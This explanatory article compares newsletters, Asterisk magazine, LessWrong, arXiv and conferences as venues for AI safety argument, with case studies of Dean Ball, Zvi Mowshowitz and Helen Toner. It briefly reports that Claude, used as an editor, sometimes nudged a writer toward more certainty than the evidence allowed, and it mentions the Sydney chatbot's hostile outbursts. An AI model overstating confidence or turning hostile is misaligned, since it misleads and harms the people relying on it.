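# Substack newsletters and magazines such as Asterisk as venues for AI safety analysis

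## How an argument is published in a newsletter, a magazine, a forum and on arXiv

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or the systems' own behaviour. They report technical results in academic papers, but much of the field's arguing happens in newsletters, a few edited magazines, public forums and preprints. There, people debate whether a company has tested a model properly, whether a proposed law would work and how soon a given danger might arrive. The same person often publishes in several of these venues.

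A newsletter here means a publication sent by email and also posted on the web, usually under the control of one author or organisation. Most personal newsletters on AI safety run on Substack, which hosts them, handles subscriptions and recommends newsletters to readers of other newsletters. At a magazine, editors select, commission and revise pieces before publication. Asterisk is the best-known magazine that regularly covers AI safety. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are linked forums where users vote on posts about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and reply in public comments. arXiv is the main server for computer science preprints, which are papers that authors make public before peer review or without it. In peer review, experts, often anonymous, assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

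The field favors blog-length argument partly because of its history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning between 2006 and 2009, then founded LessWrong for readers who wanted to discuss them. According to the *New user's guide to LessWrong*, one of his motives was the belief that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Another reason is cost. Columbia Journalism Review's *Digital Platforms and Journalistic Careers* (2022) counted 2,686 active newsletters on Substack and found that technology was the most active category, perhaps because writing about it takes little more than a computer and an internet connection. A critic of a company's safety report needs little more than that too, since the report is already online.

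### Who writes the newsletters

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, best known for its long weekly round-ups of AI news. Helen Toner, a policy scholar at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and former OpenAI board member, writes *Rising Tide*, which addresses policy questions one at a time. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel uses his newsletter to publish transcripts of long podcast conversations with researchers and executives, along with his own essays.

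Some authors work at the companies that others write about. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, writes the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes *Import AI*, which covers technical papers and policy and usually ends with a short story.

Organisations also publish newsletters. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs three, which it describes as free of advertising and paywalls because donors fund the work. One covers news and policy, another machine learning research, and the third, *AI Frontiers*, carries essays by outside specialists, much like a magazine. The boundaries between these formats hardly matter to a newcomer. Robertson and Elverlin (2025), in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, announced a directory that lists newsletters, blogs, forums, books and podcasts on a single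 page.

### How Substack makes its money

Publishing on Substack is free for the writer. If the writer charges readers, Substack takes 10 percent of subscription revenue, with payment-processing fees on top, according to *What is Substack?* (Christison, 2026). Columbia Journalism Review put typical prices at about $5 to $50 a month. A writer with 1,000 paying readers at $10 a month would take in $120,000 a year and pay Substack $12,000 of it. Stripe, which processes the payments, counts more than 50,000 paid publications and over five million paid subscriptions on the platform.

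Substack writers can choose whether to charge for each post. Substack's *Writing & Publishing* lists four levels of access: everyone, free subscribers, paid subscribers and "founding members", supporters who pay extra. A writer can also put the paywall partway through a post, so that anyone can read the opening but only subscribers can read the rest. Writers keep control of their subscriber lists, archives and intellectual property, so they can take their readers with them if they leave Substack.

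Substack newsletters send readers to one another through recommendations. A writer picks other newsletters to endorse, and in the feature's first version Substack showed those picks to each reader who had just subscribed. The recommended writer gets an email reporting how many subscribers the endorsement brought, and Substack's *Introducing recommendations* encourages that writer to recommend the other newsletter in return. A later version let writers recommend people as well as publications. New readers can deselect any of them, and posts from the rest fill their feed. Writers who already read one another can therefore send each other subscribers without involving an editor.

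Substack built its business as an alternative to advertising, but it is now testing sponsorship. *Substack adds three formats that let brands pay to open paywalled posts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a brand can buy a month of paid access for a newsletter's free subscribers, or sponsor a single paid post. The trial covers small groups of writers and brands, and Substack has published no prices. *Substack payments job listing hints at a bigger advertising push in 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company advertised a month later for a payments manager whose duties include exploring advertising income. According to the same article, co-founder Hamish McKenzie says subscriptions remain the focus.

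### One essay, five routes

Suppose an independent researcher has written a 4,000-word essay on a company's safety tests. The company says its new model gives no meaningful help to people planning cyberattacks. The researcher argues that the tests cannot support this claim because the model had too little time and poor tools. All the evidence comes from the company's published report.

A researcher publishes on Substack by opening an account, pasting in the text and pressing a button. Nobody else has to read or approve the essay first, although Substack can remove posts that break its content rules. Many authors send drafts to friends, but fact-checking, in which someone other than the author checks each factual claim against its source before publication, happens only if the author arranges it. The essay reaches the web and subscribers' inboxes within minutes, and the author decides who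 may comment. If someone points out a mistake the next day, the author can correct the web page, and can restore earlier versions of it, but can't change the emails already sent. Later readers find the essay through a search, a link or another newsletter, and cite it by author, title, date and web address. They may have to pay to check a quotation if the author has since moved the essay behind the paywall.

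Asterisk takes pitches and full drafts by email. Its magazine essays average 3,000 to 5,000 words, so the length is right, but the print magazine is a quarterly with themed issues, and a pitch has to fit the theme. The call for the Winter 2027 issue, on secrets, ran until October 31; a piece about what companies leave out of their test reports might have suited it. The editors want essays that will last and do not publish news articles, so the researcher would probably have to focus the argument less on one company and more on what such tests can establish. A shorter, more topical version could go to *Dagger*, the magazine's blog. The editors reject pitches containing AI-generated text, and an author who hears nothing within two weeks should assume the answer is no.

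If a magazine accepts a piece, its editors work through it with the author before publishing it. Asterisk's guidelines give no timetable for this, but it takes months because the magazine is quarterly. Critics mostly reply in their own newsletters or on a forum, and any later change to the text goes through the editors. Readers can cite the published essay by magazine title and issue.

LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post or comment before it appears, while established users can publish at once. The moderators can reject a first submission, normally with some feedback on why. They look for a clear introduction and some awareness of what people on the site have already argued, and they hold new users who write about AI to a particularly high standard. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. The moderators have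 since revised the policy, but they still warn that a first post co-written with AI is likely to fall short of their standards.

Readers vote on each post, and the sum of their votes, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays it. Votes from users who have earned more karma count for more. On comments, readers vote separately on whether they want to see more of something and whether they agree with it, so a well-made objection can score high on the first vote and low on the second. Any registered user, including an employee of the company, can reply directly under the essay, even years later. The author can edit the post at any time, and the software described in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* saves periodic revisions. Readers cite the post by its web address, much as they would a newsletter.

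Since January 2026, a first-time submitter to arXiv has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). A university email address is no longer enough. The endorser vouches that the paper belongs in the field and does not have to verify it. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees then consider whether the submission is scholarly in form, original and in the right category. They can move it to another category, hold it or decline it, and they give no feedback on the work. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section accepts position papers only after peer review. A researcher with an essay must therefore either get it through peer review at a conference first or turn it into a research article, for instance by rerunning its tests with more time and better tools.

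Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper that meets these requirements and reaches arXiv by 14:00 Eastern time on a Tuesday goes public at 20:00 that evening, unless moderators hold it. In a sample of nearly 64,000 papers from 2015 to 2026, the median wait was one working day in the Artificial Intelligence category and two in Computers and Society, where a paper on company safety claims might well be listed. One in ten Computers and Society papers waited 21 working days or more.

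*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice the number in September 2024, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month, so someone who writes a weekly newsletter could not post every issue there. Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to works that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).

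arXiv has no comment section, so a critic has to answer in another paper or on another site. The author can post a corrected version, but the earlier ones remain available, and arXiv will not take an announced paper down merely because its author has had second thoughts. Each paper receives a permanent identifier on the day of its announcement, which makes it easy to cite.

The fifth route is a peer-reviewed conference. In computer science, conferences fill much of the role that journals fill in other fields, and some of the large machine learning conferences now have a separate track for position papers, where this essay would belong. The organisers can reject a submission without review if it breaks the rules, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise several reviewers read it, usually without knowing who wrote it, and a more senior reviewer weighs their reports. People who submit papers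 also do much of the reviewing. ACL Rolling Review is a reviewing system shared by several language-technology conferences, and its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) requires nearly all authors to register as reviewers or risk a desk rejection.

The decision commonly comes months after submission, and the company may have released another model by then. Authors can answer the reviewers and revise before the final version. Some conferences publish the reviews, so later readers can see what the experts objected to. Once the paper is in the proceedings (the conference's published collection), changes generally require a formal correction. Readers cite it by author, title, conference and year.

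| | Substack | Asterisk | LessWrong | arXiv | Peer-reviewed conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse it | Nobody beforehand; Substack can remove it later | The editors | Moderators, if the author is new | Endorsers (for newcomers) and moderators | Organisers and reviewers |
| Who reads it before publication | Anyone the author asks | The editors | Moderators, if the author is new | Moderators, for scope and form | Several expert reviewers |
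| How long it takes | Minutes | Probably months | Minutes, or longer for a first post | Often one or two working days, sometimes weeks; position papers need peer review first | Usually months |
| Who can answer in public | Readers whom the author allows to comment | Critics writing elsewhere | Any registered user | Critics writing elsewhere | Reviewers, where the conference publishes reviews; otherwise critics writing elsewhere |
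| Whether it can change | Yes on the web, but not in sent emails | Through the editors | Yes, at any time | Through new versions; old ones stay public | Usually only by formal correction |
| How readers find and cite it | Search, links and recommendations; web address | Magazine issue and website | Karma, search and links; web address | Listings and search; permanent identifier | Proceedings; conference and year |

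### Cross-posting

AI safety authors routinely cross-post, meaning they publish the same text in two or more places. Mowshowitz's round-ups, for example, appear on both LessWrong and Substack. (Substack also uses "cross-post" for a feature that lets one newsletter share another's post with its own subscribers.) The *New user's guide to LessWrong* notes a growing number of posts from people's Substack and Medium pages. It welcomes good ones but says many of the writers show no interest in the site's readers or in what those readers have already written.

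Each copy of an essay usually has its own comments, and the author must correct each copy separately. The invented essay might get forty comments on LessWrong and five on Substack, and a subscriber who reads only the newsletter would miss a decisive objection in the longer thread. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are an exception. They share a database, as a discussion under *What's changing with the new Forum* explains, so a post on both sites has one set of comments.

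Cross-posting makes it harder to tell from the venue who has checked a text. A researcher could post an essay on Substack and LessWrong in January, revise it in response to comments, submit the new version to a conference in spring and, if the reviewers accept it, post it on arXiv in the autumn. The arXiv version has then been through expert review, but an old link to the newsletter still leads to the January draft, perhaps under the same title and with the mistakes still in it.

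## The case for newsletters: speed, reach and independence

Dean Ball started his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, because he failed to get a job. He had spent a decade at American think tanks, mostly managing other people's research, and wanted to write about AI policy full time. On January 8, 2024, an employer turned him down for what he had thought of as a dream job. In *One Down, Many To Go* (2024), an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball recalls deciding that the only way to build that career was to write about AI policy every week, in "a medium I alone controlled". He launched the newsletter less than 24 hours later.

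Ball had no formal background in policy writing, but on Substack he could publish without persuading an editor to overlook that. He chose his own subjects and deadlines, and readers sent him questions and feedback every week. He began with 40 subscribers. By December 2024, after 58 posts, he had more than 3,200, and in a *Hyperdimensional* post the following April he reported more than 7,500.

Ball also began as an opponent of AI regulation. In 2023 he had feared that governments would use AI as a pretext to control computing, and in *Hyperdimensional*'s first post he promised readers an informed case for techno-optimism. When California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of the most advanced models, he attacked it within the week in his unplanned second post, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. A year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53, because newer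 models had impressed him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, makes his case on the same platform with the same freedom. Newsletters suit anyone who has an argument and can write quickly, whichever side they take on regulation.

### From a post to the White House

Ball later worked on AI policy at the White House, and by his own account a newsletter post helped him get there. He told the story to Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. A week or two after the presidential election of November 2024, he published his proposals for the incoming administration in "Here's What I Think We Should Do", a post listed in Hyperdimensional's *Sitemap* (2024). Ball said it did "reasonably well", and people he knew to be joining the administration got in touch. Through social contacts he then met Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's choice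 to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who asked whether he would like to join the government.

Arranging the job took several more months because the office has a small budget and brings in many staff through other agencies, universities and nonprofits. Ball started in mid-April 2025, led the work on the administration's AI Action Plan and, as MeriTalk reported, left in August.

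It's hard to say how much of this Ball owed to the newsletter. Nihill's *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* quotes *Hyperdimensional* but does not present it as the reason for the appointment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) counts the newsletter among the ways Ball shaped policy, but the foundation is praising its own fellow. Ball also had ten years of think-tank contacts, a fellowship at the Mercatus Center and a record of opinion pieces in established outlets, any of which might have connected him with Kratsios. The post probably started some of the conversations that led to the offer, but nobody can tell whether he would have got the job without it. One success is also weak evidence about the chances of the next person who starts a newsletter.

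### Speed

Helen Toner launched *Rising Tide* in April 2025 and published three posts in its first five days. One of them, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), argues that society should prepare for new AI capabilities during what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between a company first demonstrating a capability and that capability spreading. Few others can copy a new capability at first, because the company has usually spent a great deal on research and computing power, but costs then fall. Toner argues that trying to stop the spread altogether is less realistic and more authoritarian than preparing for it. If a model could help people plan cyberattacks, for instance, hospitals and power companies could use the buffer to repair their systems before criminals could afford a similar model.

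A newsletter suits an argument like Helen Toner's about adaptation buffers, which needs a few pages and no new data. Toner had already shown Labenz drafts from her newsletter. He explained adaptation buffers to his own audience in the *Helen Toner* episode of The Cognitive Revolution, so the idea reached listeners who had never seen her post.

Speed matters more when the subject is in the news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The climate journalist Andy Revkin copied the statement into his newsletter that evening, in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). The next day, Fortune's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important Anthropic staff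 had publicly endorsed the concern. Two days after that, Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on his own Substack. He had already planned to explain his reasons at some point, and Coxon's resignation led him to do it that week.

Coxon made his announcement on X and also spoke to *Time*. The newsletters spread the news and added to it, but they did not break it. Benton's post is a better example of the format's advantages, because X is a poor place for a long explanation and a magazine might have taken weeks to print one.

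Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, made a similar appeal that October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked researchers to consider whether their work was pushing humanity towards disaster, and urged those who put safety first to leave. He wrote as a guest in *Transformer*, a publication about AI that has its own staff and uses Substack. Readers therefore can't assume that the author of a Substack piece worked alone.

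### Subscribers, readers and people who change their minds

Ball's subscriber counts come from Ball himself. He can see his list, so they are more reliable than an outsider's guess, but they don't measure how many people read the newsletter. Subscribers may delete every issue unread, and other people read issues through links without ever subscribing.

Recommendations make the subscriber count even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz says about half of his subscribers came from other newsletters' recommendations, although he had never actively sought any. He had also received several offers to trade endorsements and turned them all down. He estimates that his own recommendations have led to one subscription elsewhere for every two subscribers he has. But some people who subscribe through recommendations may have accepted them while signing up for another newsletter, without having read the recommended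 author.

Charging for posts also reduces their reach. Mowshowitz keeps his own posts free and asks for voluntary payments. He rarely pays to read paywalled posts because almost none of his readers could follow a discussion of them, so those posts are left out of the wider conversation. A writer who lives on subscriptions may reasonably accept that loss, but someone trying to change a law would do better to keep the post free.

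People also do not necessarily agree with what they read. Mowshowitz recommends the economist Robin Hanson's blog even though he disagrees with most of the posts. He also recommends Jan Leike's *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike had not posted for months at the time, and Mowshowitz hoped for more posts, especially ones he would strongly disagree with, because he found it useful to work out his objections.

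Likes are no better a guide to a post's influence. By the summer of 2025, Toner's post on adaptation buffers had 78 likes and her later post on unresolved debates about AI had 350. Yet the adaptation buffers post had been a topic in a long podcast interview, and nobody knows how many policymakers read either post.

### A formula for attention

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to measure what donors get for their money when they pay for videos about AI safety. Their unit, which Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, sets out in full, is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

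Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total number of minutes that people spent watching. The other three are judgements about what those minutes were worth:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random member of the human population scores 1, and influential people score more. Most audiences fall between 0.1 and 100.
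- Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers both how important it is and how well the video conveys it. Abramovitch sets the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, at 1. If you would swap two minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with the values of whoever is doing the scoring. It runs from 1, for exactly the message they want to spread, to −1 for its opposite.

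Dividing quality-adjusted minutes by cost, including the makers' time, gives a measure of cost-effectiveness. Abramovitch estimated that good channels produced about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar.

He built the formula for video but planned to extend it to articles and other media. It might be applied to a hypothetical newsletter with 5,000 subscribers as follows. If 2,000 people open an issue that takes ten minutes to read, and on average get halfway through, they spend 2,000 × 10 × 0.5 = 10,000 minutes reading. If Qa is 5, Qf is 0.8 and Qm is 0.5, their product is 2, and the total comes to 20,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the author spent 20 hours on the issue and values an hour at $50, it cost $1,000, which works out to 20 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

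Changing one number at a time shows the method's weakness. If someone notices that several legislators' aides read the newsletter and raises Qa from 5 to 50, the score rises tenfold, though nobody has read anything more. A person who dislikes the newsletter's politics could set Qm at −0.5 and conclude that the issue did 20,000 minutes' worth of harm. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 would have disagreed in this way about Ball's early posts. If the author doubles the essay's length and readers still get halfway, the score doubles, even if the second half adds nothing.

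Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about Dwarkesh Patel's YouTube channel. Chen wanted to include it because it reaches important people. Abramovitch left it out because he thought very few of the videos were about AI safety. Reaching an influential audience doesn't help a donor much if most of the content is about other subjects.

A video maker whose work Abramovitch had scored objected that watching is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to get people to act. He pointed to a short video that asked viewers to email their political representatives about the risks of AI and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. He believed that a much more elaborate video with 1.4 million views had led to many fewer emails. Abramovitch replied that people rarely change careers because of a one-minute clip, so time spent watching is a reasonable stand-in for influence.

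Both are partly right. The formula would miss emails, which are easy to count, but a count of emails would miss someone who changes jobs three years after reading an essay. Ball's post-election piece illustrates the difficulty. If he is right, its most important effect came from a handful of readers who were about to enter government. For a policy newsletter, a list of who used an argument and how would be better evidence than any total of minutes.

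### Publishing without an editor

Mowshowitz is unusually frank that the way he works makes his newsletter less accurate. He usually publishes five posts a week. On the *Don't Worry About the Vase* information page, he explains that he can't fully check every fact because he works at speed, checking is expensive and he wants to keep the newsletter free. He expects some factual and logical errors and isn't sure whether he makes too many or too few. Too few is possible because a writer who made no mistakes would probably be publishing too slowly. He tries to signal how much he trusts each source, and he leaves out claims that seem too doubtful.

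Corrections after posting are common, so he advises readers who want the most accurate text to read the website instead of the email. If an error matters to someone he has written about, he may also correct it in a later post for email readers, but saved or forwarded copies of the first email will still contain the error.

His quotations also call for some care. He marks cuts with an ellipsis and paraphrases with square brackets, but he usually doesn't mark corrections to obvious typos and capitalization or changes to paragraph breaks. He tells readers to check the original when it matters, and anyone who plans to quote a company's safety report should do so.

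He also protects his sources by letting them declare a remark off the record after making it, which most journalists do not allow, though he won't remove what he has already published. People may talk to him more openly as a result, but readers can't tell what he has left out.

Critics of newsletters rightly point out that an editor can reject a weak argument or hold it for a week while somebody checks it. A writer working alone needs the self-discipline to do the same, despite strong incentives to publish first. Subscribers who came for a writer's opinions may also reward the writer for repeating them.

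Writers answer that they have reputations to protect. At the end of his first year, Ball told subscribers that he would rather examine the interesting ways he had been wrong than praise himself. He also moderated his criticism of SB 1047 as legislators amended it, according to Labenz, who never fully agreed with him about the bill. A loyal audience evidently does not force a writer to keep his earlier views. Still, reputation is a slow check that works best on people who write about the same subjects for years and does little for a newcomer's first post.

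Comments are quicker, and those on Abramovitch's post show both their value and their limits. The video maker who had objected to the formula also wrote that the post got the viewing figures for his short clips wrong by a factor of ten and listed their cost at three times the true figure. He calculated that, with the right numbers, his clips produced 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. He added that the post credited one podcast with 17 million views when its own episodes had closer to one million. Anyone who read the comments could see that the ranking was unreliable.

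But he had seen a draft. He says that he offered to help and suggested delaying publication, and that Abramovitch refused. An editor might have insisted on the delay. The correction also depended on the right person commenting, and he did so partly because the error made his own work look bad. Mistakes that make everyone involved look good are less likely to attract such a careful comment. An author who restricts comments may also exclude the people best placed to object.

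Ball missed this kind of criticism when he worked in government. He told Labenz that public scrutiny of his ideas had proved very important to him, and that before taking the job he had written himself a letter warning that he might drift from "ground truth". He found that an official's arguments could start to follow the logic of his institution. An open newsletter gives a writer who takes criticism seriously a good deal of it for free.

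### AI tools as editors

Some lone writers now use AI to do part of an editor's job. *Writing With Robots* (Against Moloch, 2026) describes how its pseudonymous writer had Anthropic's Claude read past work, conduct a long interview about style, audience and aims, and turn the results into a detailed style guide. Claude now reads each draft against the guide and looks for weak logic, missing viewpoints, unnecessary explanation and spelling mistakes. The writer tends to copy Claude's wording without noticing, so Claude may suggest no more than one sentence at a time.

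Claude caught some problems that a good human editor would be proud to have caught. It noticed that a draft had confused the Berggruen Prize with the Berggruen Prize Essay Competition. When the writer criticised the neuroscientist Anil Seth's views on AI consciousness, Claude pointed out that Seth had made a stronger version of the argument elsewhere. This is valuable help, since critics often attack the weaker version of an argument simply because they haven't read the stronger one.

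Claude's responses made clear that it could not provide comprehensive fact-checking, partly because some websites block AI systems. Its suggestions also sometimes encouraged the writer to sound more certain than the evidence allowed. These observations date from April 2026. Newer models may well check facts better, but they still can't compare a claim with a source they can't open. An AI editor also helps only writers who want to be corrected, since others can ignore it and publish anyway.

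### Writing about an employer

People who work at AI companies know things that outside critics can only guess at, and a personal newsletter lets them explain those things in their own words. It also leaves readers wondering whose interests the writer serves. Ball faced this question when he joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's policy towards the most advanced AI.

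Before Dean Ball started at OpenAI, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would keep the newsletter going and that nobody at the company would approve or edit what he wrote there. He said he could disagree with OpenAI in public and would have refused the job otherwise. However, he might have to keep quiet about lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products and other confidential plans. His new superior, Jason Kwon, told Axios that they would not always agree, and that this was a good thing (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

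The arrangement was first tested within two weeks, over posts on X rather than the newsletter. Ball predicted that the Trump administration would eventually make it legally risky for American companies to use Chinese AI models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was arguing for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. OpenAI competes with the Chinese developers and would benefit from restrictions on their models. Axios reported in *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) that Ball clarified he had not been recommending such a policy.

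Axios reported no evidence from Sacks that OpenAI had influenced the post. But Ball's promise of independence could not settle the matter, because it concerned only who approves his writing. An employee's salary, and perhaps his friendships, can make some conclusions more comfortable than others even if he writes every word himself. Ball expected no stark disagreements with OpenAI, since he had joined partly because he shared its aims. In August he also began writing for a blog on OpenAI's website, which he opened with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). The post carries a notice that it gives his views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

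An insider's omissions can matter more than what he or she writes. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, news reports linked the decision to a supposed research breakthrough called Q*. Toner, who was on the board, knew the story was false but did not correct it for more than a year, because doing so might have revealed confidential research. She had good reasons, but people reading her work in the meantime could not have known that she knew the truth.

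Leaving a company removes some of these pressures but can bring others. Benton published his criticism after leaving Anthropic, when he was about to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI intended to be safe. When he urged researchers to leave their companies, he told them that groups like his needed people like them. Neither man hid his interest. Having an interest does not make an argument wrong, and readers can take it into account when the author states it plainly.

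Mowshowitz has no such employer, but he consults for $1,000 an hour, or $500 for some non-commercial projects, and clients can hire him to write a post. He says he can usually write one in three hours if he already knows what he thinks, so a commercial client might pay $3,000. He refuses work he believes would do net harm. He does not mention on the page listing these terms whether a commissioned post would carry a label. It should, because a reader who knows that a company paid for an assessment of its safety tests will want to check the assessment more carefully.

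## The case for edited magazines: Asterisk as the main example

When Clara Collier announced Asterisk on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, a reader asked whether she would use peer review. She replied that Asterisk was "a popular magazine, not a scientific journal", and that she would choose the pieces herself, consulting colleagues and subject experts where appropriate. Pieces get much less checking this way than under peer review, but more than Zvi Mowshowitz's posts get before he publishes them.

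Collier planned a quarterly rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She wanted to reach people who shared the movement's concerns but did not routinely read its forum. She chose the name partly because she liked footnotes and the habit of investigating claims. Asterisk is still a quarterly, but it has added *Dagger* and now calls itself the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area. AI is one of many subjects it covers. Its eleventh issue included a discussion of how copies of Anthropic's Claude behave when they talk to each other, as well as essays on vaccines, census-taking and African cities.

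### How the editors choose and check a piece

A pitch to Asterisk is a few paragraphs explaining the idea, the sources, any reporting the essay would need and any relevant credentials. Asterisk looks for essays that start with a very specific question and show how the writer answered it. In 2024 it paid $2,000 for a piece of up to 4,000 words, according to Writing Launch's *Updates & Calls*. The editors especially welcome counterintuitive ideas, which is a good way to get interesting essays but makes checking more important, since surprising claims are often wrong.

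Jonathan Mann's forecast of American technology jobs, in the 2023 AI issue, is an example of what the editors mean by showing your work. He predicted that employment in computer and mathematical occupations would grow 5.5 percent between 2023 and 2025. He started with the 4 percent growth he expected without language models, added 3.5 percent for new industries and 1 percent for extra demand in existing ones, and subtracted 3 percent for lost jobs. He explained how he reached each number and named the government statistics that would show whether he was right. A reader who expected 6 percent of jobs to disappear could change that figure and get 2.5 percent growth.

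All this takes time. The editors began commissioning the AI issue in January 2023, expecting mainly to have to convince outsiders that AI was dangerous at all. By the time it came out in June, *Time* had put the subject on its cover and Britain's prime minister had called AI an existential risk. The editors instead had to write an introduction for readers who had already heard the warnings and doubted them.

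Asterisk intended to check facts from the start. Its 2022 announcement advertised part-time work for copy editors and fact-checkers, preferably fact-checkers who knew the subjects. Asterisk's AI issue, *03* (2023), credited four copy editors and two fact-checkers. The current masthead lists an editor in chief, a managing editor, a publisher, and people responsible for design and the website, but no copy editors or fact-checkers.

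The editors may still check claims themselves or hire freelancers whom they don't list. Asterisk calls its team "pedantic, and proud of it", but neither its About page nor its guide for contributors explains who checks what. Readers therefore can't assume that anyone other than the author and editor has compared an essay's claims with their sources.

### A debate with numbers

For its AI issue, Asterisk asked Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, to write about whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. They disagreed, so they wrote the piece as a dialogue.

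In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu (2023) agree to assume AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Income per person grew by about 2 percent a year in the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20 percent. Ten years at that rate multiplies income by 1.2¹⁰, or about six, which takes roughly 90 years at 2 percent. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

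Besiroglu's argument starts with an economy's need for capital, labour and ideas. If you double the machines and the workers, you can build a second copy of every factory and double output. But twice as many workers also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. Human populations grow slowly, which limits this effect. Companies can build computer chips much faster, so a workforce of AI systems could make growth accelerate.

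Clancy replied with a simple model of bottlenecks. Suppose invention requires many different tasks, and machines take over half of them. If the displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks, invention goes no faster, because the human half takes as long as before. If they can retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and invention takes half the time. Now suppose machines take over 1 percent of tasks each year while every task becomes 1 percent harder. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent, much as it did in the twentieth century. For growth to become explosive, automation must either speed up a great deal or cover every task.

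Besiroglu thought AI would speed up growth. He estimated that even if machines could do only 75 percent of tasks, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and he expected an increase at least that large. Clancy pointed out that industry had also multiplied its machines without accelerating growth. He listed many things that could slow AI down, including drug trials, licensing rules and the time crops take to grow, and argued that they would add up even if no single one was decisive. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations, which Clancy found speculative.

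By the end, Besiroglu recommended a probability between 25 and 75 percent. Clancy suggested meeting again when income per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2 percent growth and six at 20 percent.

The dialogue makes it easy to see that the main disagreement is over whether AI will take over tasks in a rush or gradually, as earlier machines did. Later that year, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assessed nine counterarguments in a preprint, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, more systematically than a conversation could. But in the preprint the believers both state the objections and answer them, while in Asterisk Clancy could say that an answer had not convinced him. The magazine did limit the length, and in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* Clancy directed readers to a podcast with another 40 minutes of discussion that had not fitted.

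The debate did not settle the question. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) described the preprint and an earlier report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Clancy had made a similar point in the magazine about economic models. Two years after the debate, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, still saw "no sign of convergence" among people who study AI's economic effects.

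### A review and its corrections

In September 2025 Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier says she worries about superintelligence too, but she calls the book less coherent than the pair's earlier writing.

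Her main complaint is that the argument depends on a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better, and that the authors barely defend this assumption. If progress is more continuous, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they face a dangerous one. She also says the authors use facts about current AI only when it suits their argument. They treat the hostile outbursts of "Sydney", a 2023 Microsoft chatbot, as a sign of how strangely AI can develop, but don't mention that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

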